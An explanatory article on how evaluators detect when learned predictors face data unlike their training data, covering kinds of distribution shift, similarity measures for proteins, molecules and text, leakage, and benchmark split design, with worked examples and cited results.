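# Detecting when learned predictors move too far from their training data to be reliable

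## What does it mean for a model to leave its training data?

A learned predictor is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers collect many cases with known answers, called training data, and adjust the program until its outputs match those answers well, instead of writing the rules themselves. Spam filters, credit-scoring models, protein structure models and chatbots all work this way. They tend to do well on cases that resemble their training data. On other cases they may do well or badly, and the output usually looks the same either way. Evaluators therefore try to measure how far a new case is from the training data, and at what distance the predictions stop being worth using.

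### Why a good test score may not travel

Each training example pairs an input, say a photograph, with a label, the correct answer ("cat"). The model makes a prediction, a loss function turns the mismatch between prediction and label into a number, and the training procedure nudges the model's internal settings so that the average loss over the $n$ examples falls:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

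Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $l$ the loss. Users care about the expected loss over every case the model will ever be given. The Dive into Deep Learning textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that developers can't collect that whole population, so they minimise the average loss on the training sample instead. How well this approximates the expected loss depends on how well the sample represents the population.

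A flexible model can also memorise its examples, so developers train it on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning relies on. The held-out score fairly measures performance on new cases from the same source. But a random split gives both parts the same hospitals, cameras and quirks, so any shortcut that works on one part also works on the other. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on held-out images from that engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

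Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) measured a failure of this kind in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. They trained a standard image-recognition network five times to spot tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a dataset called TBX11K, then averaged the five versions' probabilities for each image. They evaluated this combined model by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tuberculosis image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without the disease (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Its AUROC was 0.999 on held-out TBX11K images and 0.629 on each of two outside collections, Shenzhen and Montgomery. Harder comparison images can't explain the drop. The outside collections' comparison images are all normal X-rays, while half of TBX11K's show other illnesses, and those images made the task harder for all four of the other models in the study.

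Medical statisticians call it internal validation when a model is tested on data from the same source as its training data, and external validation when the data come from a different source. Some results carry over to different data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when researchers retrained well-known image classifiers on a deliberately different dataset, the models ranked in the same order. Their absolute accuracies do not carry over, even between similar datasets, and someone relying on a prediction needs to know the absolute accuracy.

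A held-out score can mislead even for data from the same source if there is leakage, meaning that test cases are identical or very similar to training cases, because the model can then score by recall. Akhtar and colleagues also compared four ready-made models on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese X-ray collection. CheXficient scored highest, at 0.878, but VinDr-CXR is among its documented training sources, so they don't treat the result as evidence about new data. They also couldn't rule out leakage for the other three models, because the training collections were too large or private to check completely.

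### Kinds of shift

A distribution, in this context, is the pattern of how often each kind of case turns up and with which answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now meets. Cases from the changed distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, a collection of tests for models under shift, write the condition formally as

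$$P^{te}(X,Y) \neq P^{tr}(X,Y)$$

that is, the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ differs between test and training.

If out-of-distribution (OOD) meant any data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, almost everything would be OOD, since no two sources match exactly. Working definitions are narrower, but they disagree, so an "OOD accuracy" means little without the definition behind it. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reserves the term for visual concepts that have no class of their own in the training set, such as microscope images shown to a classifier of everyday objects. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) apply it to patients beyond the 90th percentile of a dissimilarity score. For some datasets, Yu and colleagues use the subgroup on which models perform worst as the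 OOD data.

In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after dark, but the brightness and contrast of the images have changed.

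Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same bottle depends on the region. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight but the photographs stay the same. A method that looks only at inputs could not detect this change.

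In subpopulation shift, the test data contains groups that were present in the training data, but in different proportions. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the training images show mostly blond women and black-haired men, while the test images show mostly blond men. Subpopulation shift often counts as a special case of covariate shift, but it deserves its own name because individual test photographs may not look unusual. The training data did include blond men, though only a small proportion.

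A change in the recorded inputs doesn't always reveal which type of shift has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening drops, customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a database fault may have written zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The recorded inputs can shift in the same way in both cases, but with the fault, a zero no longer means that the customer has stopped listening, as it did in training.

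### Benign and harmful shift

A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy and benign otherwise. *Failing Loudly* (2018) separated "malignant" shifts from benign ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argued that a warning system should ignore benign shifts because they require neither retraining nor an expert's attention.

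Harmful and harmless shifts can be hard to tell apart from the inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, using 14 datasets with a known shift in each. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a margin they derived from their sample size, and seven shifts met this criterion. Accuracy fell by 83.5 points on Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest from terrain data, but rose by 9.4 points on Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns a high income. Twelve of the fifteen existing detectors in the comparison still raised an alarm on practically every batch of the shifted Adult data, correctly detecting that the data had changed but giving no useful warning about accuracy.

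Nguyen and colleagues propose a mechanism by which accuracy can rise on unfamiliar data, though the underlying theory covers only an idealised, one-layer version of these models. When new rows resemble none of the training examples, the model gives nearly the same default answer for all of them, so its accuracy is the share of rows for which that answer is right. In the Adult data, high incomes are rarer among women, so a default answer of "low income" is right more often for them. In Covertype, the new rows came mostly from high ground, with forest types that the default answer got wrong. How much accuracy suffers therefore depends on the model and the correct labels as well as on the distance from the training data.

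### Three tasks under one name

"Detecting distribution shift" can refer to any of three jobs.

Detection can involve three different tasks. The first is to judge whether a single input is unfamiliar, so that a person can check that case or the system can withhold its prediction. The second is to judge whether a whole batch has changed, which requires a statistical comparison between two collections of data. A batch can change without containing any unusual input, and an otherwise ordinary batch can contain a bizarre one. The third is to judge whether accuracy has fallen, which is easy with labels but hard without them. Yu and colleagues treat estimating a trained model's accuracy on unlabelled cases as a separate problem.

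An invented example shows how the jobs relate. Suppose a model is right on 95% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones. If a fraction $u$ of the cases is unfamiliar, overall accuracy is

$$0.95\,(1-u) + 0.55\,u = 0.95 - 0.40\,u$$

| Unfamiliar share | Overall accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Of these, on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90 | 45 |
| 20% | 87% | 130 | 90 |
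| 30% | 83% | 170 | 135 |
| 40% | 79% | 210 | 180 |
| 50% | 75% | 250 | 225 |

The model and its accuracy within each group are the same in every row, and only the mix of cases changes. The single-input job is to identify which cases belong to the unfamiliar group, the batch job is to detect that their share has risen from 10% to 50%, and the accuracy job is to detect the fall from 91% to 75%. If the model were 95% accurate on unfamiliar cases too, the first two jobs would have the same answers, but accuracy would not fall and the shift would be benign. With a pure concept shift, accuracy drops even though the inputs look normal, both individually and together.

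The example also shows that an overall score can hide large differences between groups of cases. A model that scores 75% could be mediocre on all its cases, or excellent on half of them and close to guessing on the rest. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. Using records of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals, they fitted the model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process until each hospital had been tested. At all five, the error was markedly higher for patients dissimilar to the training data than for the rest. The hospital-wide error hid this difference because it is exactly a weighted average of the errors in the groups.

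### Why there may be no edge

Dividing cases into "similar" and "different" is a simplification, because a case can be familiar in some respects and new in others, like an ordinary patient with one rare condition. When evaluators rank cases by similarity to the training data, they often find that error rises gradually as similarity falls. At one of the Dutch hospitals, error rose slowly as patients became less similar, then jumped in the least similar tenth. At two of the others, the rise was less pronounced. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that no clear cut-off separates "similar" from "different" patients, and they report results along the whole range as well as on either side of their chosen cut-off.

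A threshold is the similarity or confidence score below which one stops relying on the predictions. When accuracy falls gradually, the data alone can't determine where to set it. In another invented example, six equally large groups of cases, ordered from most to least familiar, have accuracies of 95, 91, 84, 76, 66 and 55%. Someone who needs every group to be at least 90% accurate can keep only the first two. Someone who accepts an average of 90% across the groups kept can keep the first three. But predictions in the third group are wrong 16% of the time, so the average may not reassure someone who depends on one of them.

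Deciding whether a shift is harmful involves the same choice. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) defines harm using a tolerance, the increase in error that the user will accept before an alarm. In the two-group model, where accuracy starts at 91%, a tolerance of five points makes the shift harmful once the unfamiliar share passes 22.5%. A tolerance of ten points raises that threshold to 35%. Theorists have tried to bound the error on a new source in advance, as in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), but users must still decide how much error is too much.

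A cut-off that works on one data source may not work on another. For each of four ready-made models, Akhtar and colleagues picked the score cut-off that caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. It still caught 95% of cases in only four of the sixteen trials. Two of those four successes mean little, because the model flagged nearly everyone and correctly cleared fewer than 5% of the people without tuberculosis. These cut-offs were for diagnosing disease, but a cut-off for deciding when to trust a model faces the same difficulty.

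### Failure without a signal

A learned predictor generally returns an answer even when an input is unlike its training data, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives something it can't handle. A protein structure model returns a complete set of atomic coordinates for a sequence unlike any it was fitted to. Similarly, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs divides its probability between those two labels whatever the picture shows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs. High confidence in a label therefore doesn't show that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data.

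Comparing predictions with true outcomes would expose the errors, but the outcomes tend to become known late. Leest and colleagues note that a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan, and that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. Some outcomes are never learned. Meanwhile, the model keeps producing predictions that look the same as usual, and people act on them.

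## How is a new case compared with the training data?

To measure how far a new case is from the training data, an evaluator needs a similarity function, a rule that scores how alike two cases are. The evaluator uses it to compare the new case with each training case, then combines the scores into a single number. Biologists compare proteins by sequence or structure, chemists compare molecules by fragments or shape, and language researchers compare texts by wording or meaning. Every similarity function ignores most of the information about a case, so the same case can look familiar under one function and new under another.

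### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or residue, in the chain. An alignment program places one string above another and inserts gaps so that as many similar letters as possible line up. Sequence identity is the percentage of positions where the letters match. Here is a short invented alignment:

```
M K T A Y I A K Q R - -
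- - T A Y - A K H R L E
```

Seven positions pair a letter with a letter, and six of those pairs match. One gap falls inside the alignment, opposite the I, and each sequence hangs over the other by two letters at one end. Six matches is the numerator, but there are several denominators in use:

| Divide the six matches by | Count | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 7 | 86% |
| Letter pairs plus internal gaps | 8 | 75% |
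| Letters in the shorter sequence | 9 | 67% |
| Letters plus internal gaps, in whichever sequence has fewer | 10 | 60% |

With a cut-off of 70%, the pair would count as similar under two of these formulas but not under the other two. Raghava and Barton (2006), in *Quantification of the variation in percentage identity for protein sequence alignments*, applied all four to 1,028 pairs of real proteins. The formulas gave identical results for only 20 pairs, and the largest difference was 11.5 percentage points. Switching between three alignment programs changed the result by up to 14.6 points. For one pair, the programs gave 3.9%, 11.7% and 18.5%. Changing both formula and program could shift identity by 22 points. The average shift was 5.3 points for pairs at or below 30% identity and 2.7 points for the rest, so percentage identity is least certain for distant relatives, the cases an evaluator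 worries about.

Identity counts every mismatch the same, whether the two amino acids are chemically close or completely different. It also makes no correction for matches that arise by chance. Raghava and Barton preferred a Z-score,

$$Z = \frac{V - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

where $V$ is the pair's alignment score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores after a program has shuffled the letters of both sequences many times. On alignments made from sequence alone, the Z-score had a correlation of 0.84 with structural similarity, against 0.80 for the best of the identity formulas.

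High identity can also be misleading when the alignment covers only a short stretch of the protein. *PLINDER* (Durairaj, Adeshina and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large collection of proteins with molecules bound to them, therefore multiplies identity by coverage, the fraction of the new protein that the alignment spans. An identity of 90% over a third of the protein counts as 30%.

### Protein structures

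Two proteins can fold into nearly the same shape although few of their letters match. The TM-score compares the shapes directly. A program lays one structure over the other, measures the distance $d_i$ between each pair of corresponding residues, and looks for the superposition that gives the highest value of

$$\text{TM} = \max\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L_{ali}}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}\right]$$

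where $L_{ali}$ is the number of paired residues and $L$ is a protein length. A pair that coincides exactly adds 1 to the sum, a pair separated by the distance $d_0$ adds 0.5, and a pair far apart adds almost nothing. One badly placed tail therefore can't dominate the score.

In *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, Zhang and Skolnick made $d_0$ depend on protein size because earlier scores varied with size even for random pairs. The teaching page *Protein structure-similarity scores* gives the scale for a protein of $L$ residues as $d_0 = 1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15} - 1.8$ ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), with a floor of 0.5 Å. This is about 3.7 Å for 100 residues and 6.4 Å for 300. Unrelated proteins score around 0.17, according to *Ranking near-native candidate protein structures via random forest classification*, and a score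 above 0.5 suggests very similar folds.

The choice of $L$ matters when the proteins differ in length. *Impact of structure space continuity on protein fold classification* sets $L$ to the shorter length for a "local" score and to the mean length for a "global" one. If a 100-residue protein fits perfectly onto part of a 300-residue protein, the local score is 1 and the global score is 0.5.

The TM-score sums over the whole chain, so small local changes barely affect it. A drug may touch only a couple of dozen residues, and two proteins can score close to 1 even if a loop blocks the drug's site in one of them. The score also requires a structure for the new protein, which must be predicted if only the sequence is known.

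### Small molecules

Chemists usually compare small molecules by their fingerprints, lists of zeros and ones that record which fragments a molecule contains. To make a Morgan fingerprint (also known as ECFP), a program starts at each atom, records the atom and its bonds, and then records larger fragments by moving outward one bond at a time up to a set radius, often two. It converts each fragment into a number that gives a position in a list of, say, 1,024 or 2,048 bits, and sets that bit to 1.

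The Tanimoto coefficient is the number of bits set in both fingerprints divided by the number set in at least one:

$$T = \frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of bits set for each molecule, and $c$ is the number they share. If one molecule has 20 bits set, the other has 22, and they share 12, then 30 different bits are set in total and $T = 12/30 = 0.40$. Some researchers prefer the Dice coefficient, $2c/(a+b)$, which is 0.57 for the same two molecules. Durairaj and colleagues use Tanimoto and *Harmonic Torsional Diffusion for Protein-Ligand Flexible Docking* (2026) uses Dice, so a cut-off of 0.5 would mean different things in the two papers.

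The fingerprint sets the same bit whether a fragment occurs once or five times, and unrelated fragments sometimes share a bit. It doesn't record three-dimensional shape, and in its usual form it doesn't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. The Tanimoto coefficient is also sensitive to differences in size. If a small molecule sets 10 bits and a larger one sets the same 10 plus 30 more, the score is 10/40 = 0.25, although the larger molecule may contain the smaller one. Drug chemists often build a large molecule from a small one that already binds, and this measure rates the two as dissimilar.

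### Molecules in their binding pockets

A molecule bound to a protein is a ligand, and its pose is its position and shape in the binding pocket. The standard way to compare two poses is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), an average distance between matching atoms. If the ligands are different, a program must first decide which atoms match, usually by finding the largest fragment the ligands share. *Structure-Based Ligand Discovery* (Leung, 2019) gives an example where this method fails. Two ligands overlapped well in the same pocket, with their rings aligned, but their largest shared fragment sat in a different place in each pose. The RMSD was therefore 6.9 Å, far above the 2 Å limit that researchers commonly accept for a correct pose.

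Leung's replacement, SuCOS, needs no matching of atoms. It is half chemical overlap and half shape overlap:

$$\text{SuCOS} = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,V$$

$V$ is the fraction of the reference ligand's volume that the other ligand covers. For $F$, a program marks eight kinds of chemical feature on both ligands, such as aromatic rings and groups that donate or accept hydrogen bonds. It adds up the overlaps between features of the same kind that lie within 2.5 Å of each other, divides by the number of features in the smaller ligand, and caps the result at 1. The misjudged pair scored 0.57, just above Leung's threshold of 0.55 for a conserved pose. Swapping the two ligands can change the score, because a large ligand can cover all of a small reference's volume, but a small ligand can't cover all of a large one's.

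SuCOS contains no information about the protein. Pocket coverage supplies some. Let $B_a$ be the set of residues close to the ligand in the new complex, typically within 6 Å, and $B_b$ the same for a training complex. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|B_a \cap \text{aligned}(B_b)|}{|B_a|}$$

where "aligned" means the residues of the new protein that line up with those in $B_b$. If the new pocket has 20 residues and 10 of them line up with pocket residues in the training complex, coverage is 0.5. The ten could all be different amino acids, since coverage depends only on their positions. Durairaj and colleagues also define a stricter version that counts only identical residues. If six of the ten match, that version gives 0.3.

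In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) multiply SuCOS by coverage and scale the product from 0 to 100. A SuCOS of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.5 give $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 30$. They sorted the 2,600 complexes in their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, by this SuCOS–pocket similarity and found that accuracy rose with it.

Multiplication makes sense if a training complex helps only when it has a similar ligand in a similar pocket. But a low product doesn't tell anyone which of the two was missing:

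| SuCOS | Coverage | Product × 100 | Average × 100 | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50 | the pocket |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 50 | the ligand's pose |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | 30 | most of both |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 49 | 70 | some of both |

The first three rows would all fall into the lowest group in Runs N' Poses (0 to 20), where Škrinjar and colleagues found both of the lopsided kinds. The group's overall accuracy could therefore hide a large difference between those two kinds. The last row shows that multiplying two fairly high similarities can also give a product below 50.

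Averaging has the opposite fault, because high similarities can hide a low one. *Harmonic Torsional Diffusion for Protein-Ligand Flexible Docking* averages the similarities of the ligands, the protein sequences and the sets of residues that touch the ligand. A complex with 0.9 for ligand and protein but no shared contacts would score 0.6, which suggests moderate familiarity even though the ligand binds in a new place. Reporting the individual similarities next to the combined score avoids both problems.

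In CASP16, a 2024 contest, teams predicted structures that had not yet been published. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, scored the contest's complexes with the same product, on a scale from 0 to 1. The complex with the human protein WDR55 scored 0, while the others scored between 0.3 and 0.9. WDR55 belongs to the WD-repeat proteins, a large family with many known structures, but it lacked a well-characterised binding site. Its score means that no known complex had a matching ligand in a matching pocket, not that the protein was unlike anything in the database.

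The method can also give a high score to a ligand that sits back to front in a familiar pocket, because Škrinjar and colleagues superpose only the two ligands, not the proteins, before computing SuCOS. They tried superposing proteins and pockets too, but the scores then depended too much on how well the proteins fitted.

The calculation also requires the true pose of the new ligand, which is unknown until someone solves the structure by experiment. This works for a benchmark, where the structures are already solved. A chemist who wants to know in advance whether to trust a prediction has only a sequence and a chemical formula, and must either use sequence identity and fingerprints or compute SuCOS from a predicted pose that may be wrong.

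### Text

The simplest measures for text count shared wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words (or tokens, the word pieces that language models process). If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a new text and $G_n(D)$ the set in the training data, then

$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{|G_n(x) \cap G_n(D)|}{|G_n(x)|}$$

If the training data contain only the sentence "the nurse gave the patient two tablets", the new sentence "the nurse gave the patient ten tablets" shares three of its five three-word runs with them. Its overlap is 0.60, although the dose is five times as large. "The patient got two tablets from the nurse" describes the original event but has an overlap of 0. Counting single words instead would give it a high overlap. Short runs often match by chance in a large collection of text, while long runs rarely match unless the text was copied.

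Embeddings are meant to catch similar meaning in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. For $u = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$. Doubling every number in $v$ changes nothing, because only direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and what they capture depends on how someone trained the embedding model. Two contract clauses that differ by a "not" may end up close together. The embedding model is a learned predictor too, so it may place unfamiliar text badly, just where a reliable distance matters most.

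The same approach works outside language. In *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried comparing drug molecules using embeddings from two chemical language models. Researchers can also use the internal values of the predictor under test to measure how unfamiliar a case is to that model.

### From many comparisons to one score

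Each function so far compares two cases, and a training set may hold millions. Most evaluators keep only the nearest training case, that is, the highest similarity:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_{t \in T} s(x,t)$$

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues do this for molecules and proteins, and Gilson and colleagues for protein–ligand complexes. The alternatives are to average over the $k$ nearest cases or to count the training cases above some similarity. These can disagree completely. In this invented example, the average covers the five nearest cases and the count includes everything at 0.5 or higher:

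| New case | Similarity to training cases | Nearest | Average of five | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.95, the rest at 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1 |
| B | five at 0.70, the rest at 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 5 |
| C | forty at 0.55, the rest at 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 40 |

Case A is the most familiar by its nearest neighbour, B by the average and C by the count. The useful ranking depends on how the model works. A model that can recall single examples should do best on A, while one that learns a pattern only after seeing it many times should do better on C.

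Škrinjar and colleagues used both kinds of score. Their main score is the SuCOS–pocket similarity to the nearest training complex. For each ligand, they also counted the training complexes that contain a near-identical molecule (fingerprint Tanimoto similarity above 0.9) bound to any protein. Ligands with more than 100 such matches, many of them common biological molecules, accounted for most of the successes at low SuCOS–pocket similarity, which the nearest-case score alone would not have explained. The public copy of the benchmark, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses Dataset*, includes only the similarity to the closest earlier complex, but Škrinjar and colleagues released all the comparisons separately.

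Leung faced the same choice in a different task, ranking candidate drugs by their SuCOS scores against several known fragments. Using the highest score worked better for some of the four proteins in the study, while using a cumulative score worked better for others.

Adding training data can raise a nearest-case score but never lower it. The same protein may score 30 against an older model's training set and 80 against a newer one's, so a comparison of models has to score it against each model's own training set.

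### Searching large training sets

The computation needed to compare every pair of cases grows quickly, because doubling a dataset quadruples the number of pairs. PLINDER's 449,383 complexes with relevant ligands form about 100 billion pairs. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues processed up to 400,000 protein sequences within a day on 32 processor cores with 200 gigabytes of memory.

Fast search programs avoid most full alignments by discarding unlikely matches early. MMseqs2, which searches protein sequences, looks for short strings of letters that are identical or similar in two sequences and occur in matching positions. It fully aligns only the sequences that pass this test. Foldseek does something similar for three-dimensional structures. It converts each structure into a string by assigning every residue one of twenty letters according to the shape of its surroundings, then searches the strings.

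But a search can miss relatives. Durairaj and colleagues ran both programs with a minimum identity of 20%, at most 5,000 hits per search, and an E-value below 0.01 (the E-value is the number of equally good matches to expect by chance). Foldseek can find relatives with less than 20% identity, but the identity minimum removes them. In large protein families, the cap on hits could exclude the complex with the most similar ligand, because the program ranks hits by how well the proteins align. A count of near cases also can't exceed the cap.

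If a search misses a similar training case, the new case looks less like the training data than it is, which can hide leakage. Škrinjar and colleagues search with Foldseek and say they can't be sure of finding every similar training case, because alignment and superposition sometimes fail. They also left out training structures in which a long peptide or a strand of DNA or RNA fills the pocket, although a model might learn from these how a small molecule binds.

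An exhaustive search is possible when all cases fit a common template. Antibodies share a basic layout, and *KA-Search, a method for rapid and exhaustive sequence identity search*, writes each one into the same 200 numbered positions. A computer can then compare an antibody with a huge collection at once by checking each position. Users can also restrict the comparison to chosen positions, such as the loops that bind the target, so that matches elsewhere don't raise the score.

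### When measures disagree

How much a test set overlaps with the training data can depend on the similarity measure. Durairaj and colleagues built a split in which no test complex scored 50 or more out of 100 for pocket-structure similarity to any training complex. With a cut-off of 30 for both sequence and ligand-fingerprint similarity, 37% of the test complexes still had a similar training complex by sequence, and 58% did by ligand fingerprint. They consider this acceptable for docking, where the model has to place a given ligand in a given protein, because the similar ligands bind to different pockets. They expect ligand similarity to matter more for a model that generates new ligands.

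Škrinjar and colleagues argue that two common cut-offs accept too many complexes as new. The developers of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts proteins together with their ligands, used these cut-offs, 40% sequence identity and 85% fingerprint similarity, when validating it. Škrinjar and colleagues show complexes that fall below one of these limits but have nearly the same ligand pose in nearly the same pocket as a training complex. The examples are convincing, but they don't establish how often a 40% filter fails. The sequence identities are measured against the training complex with the highest SuCOS–pocket similarity, and another training protein might be close enough in sequence for the filter to exclude the test complex.

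A measure's name can misdescribe what it measures. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) found neither of two existing classifications suitable for scoring how new a protein's pocket was. A table in PLINDER seemed to group similar pockets, but about nine in ten of its groups had a single member, and every test pocket counted as new under it. Standard protein-family labels classify the whole protein, which the study already covered with sequence similarity. The study instead used the highest pocket similarity to anything available before the model's training cut-off.

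Fernández-Díaz and colleagues propose choosing the similarity measure by experiment. They first look for measures that can produce usable test sets over a wide range of similarity cut-offs. Among those, they choose the one under which accuracy falls most steadily as the test cases become less similar to the training data. They tried this on six datasets of drug properties, such as toxicity and how long a drug stays in the body. A detailed fingerprint called MAPc did best on three of them, and other measures did best on the rest. The test is sensible, but it favours whichever measure best tracks the errors of the models in the trial. A different measure may work better for a model that relies on other features of the molecules.

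## How is accuracy measured as similarity falls?

An evaluator who has chosen a similarity function still needs test cases at several distances from the training data. One option is to split a dataset repeatedly, giving the training and test sets less in common each time, and train a new model on each split. Another is to keep one trained model and sort its test cases by their similarity to the training data. Most published accuracies instead come from a single split, and their meaning depends on how the developers made that split.

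### Random splits

A random test set comes from the same source as the training data, and in biology many test cases have close relatives in the training set. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) used 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) that kill bacteria or stop their growth to train and test two models of peptide potency, one linear and one a small neural network. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and measured potency. Over ten random splits, the correlation averaged 0.664 for the network and 0.599 for the linear model.

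In one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides with at least 80% sequence identity to their nearest training peptide, and 0.498 for the 231 with 50% or less. The first group was much larger, so it largely determined the overall score.

### Time splits

In a time split, developers train on data up to a cutoff date and test on data released later. This imitates real use, but scientists keep studying the same proteins and drug series, so a new structure can be nearly identical to an old one. Walters notes in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that many papers on co-folding models, which predict a protein and its bound molecules together, rely on a time split.

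EquiBind, an early neural network for placing ligands in proteins, was tested on a time split with a cut-off at the start of 2019. *TEMPL* (Fülöp, Šícho and Dehaen, 2025) tested how well copying alone performs on the same split. Its program looks up similar proteins in the training data, finds the training ligand that shares the largest fragment with the new one, and fixes the shared atoms in the training ligand's position. It placed 22.1% of the test ligands within 2 Å of the true pose. The published rates are 5.5% for EquiBind and 38.2% for DiffDock, a later network, though the comparison is approximate because Fülöp and colleagues first removed large peptides and sugars. On a random sample of the older complexes, copying worked for 41.3%, so the time split did remove some of the near copies. On PoseBusters, a more demanding set of complexes, it worked for 8.9%.

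The Runs N' Poses benchmark also starts from a time split, at 30 September 2021. In the case counts from Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, 1,470 of the 2,073 test systems (71%) have a SuCOS–pocket similarity of 50 or more to something in the training data, and only 76 (4%) score below 20. Average accuracy over all the systems would therefore mostly reflect performance on complexes similar to those in the training data.

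### Splits at one cut-off

Evaluators test a model on less familiar cases by grouping similar cases and putting each group entirely into either the training data or the test data. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the rings and connecting chains left after removing the side groups. Biologists group proteins by sequence similarity.

In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four such splits of 718,800 drug–protein pairs. They trained twelve model designs on each split to predict how strongly the drug binds to the protein. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

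| Groups held out | Similarity to nearest training molecule (median) | Similarity to nearest training protein (median) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| Clusters of similar molecules | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.945 |
| Clusters of similar proteins | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.299 |
| Both molecules and proteins | 0.62 | 0.14 | 1.321 |

A typical error grew from about ninefold to about twentyfold when the proteins were new, which neither molecule split could have shown. The design that ranked first on the first three splits came last on the fourth. The fourth split has less training data because Chung and colleagues had to discard every pair whose molecule and protein fell on different sides. To test whether this caused the reversal, they cut the protein split's training data from about 511,000 pairs to 352,000 to match. The ranking did not reverse there, so a shortage of data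 alone doesn't explain the result on the fourth split.

Splitting data by cluster doesn't always keep test cases below the stated similarity to the training data. Chung and colleagues clustered molecules at a similarity of 0.60, yet at least half of the test molecules in that split had a similarity of 0.68 or higher to a training molecule. Their program compares each molecule with the centre of a cluster, and two molecules near the edges of neighbouring clusters can be more alike than either is to its own centre. Lavertu and colleagues found the same problem with clusters from the search program MMseqs2, where many test peptides still had relatives in the training set above the intended limit of 50% identity.

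The paper's own program, Refnd, links similar peptides in a graph, keeps densely linked groups together, and deletes any training peptide that still has a link to a test peptide. With training sets of equal size, the neural network's correlation fell from 0.664 on random splits to 0.575 on MMseqs2 splits and 0.505 on Refnd splits. The linear model's correlation fell from 0.599 to 0.553 and 0.516. The linear model's small lead on Refnd splits is well within the variation between splits, so the network seems to have lost its advantage and the two models look roughly tied.

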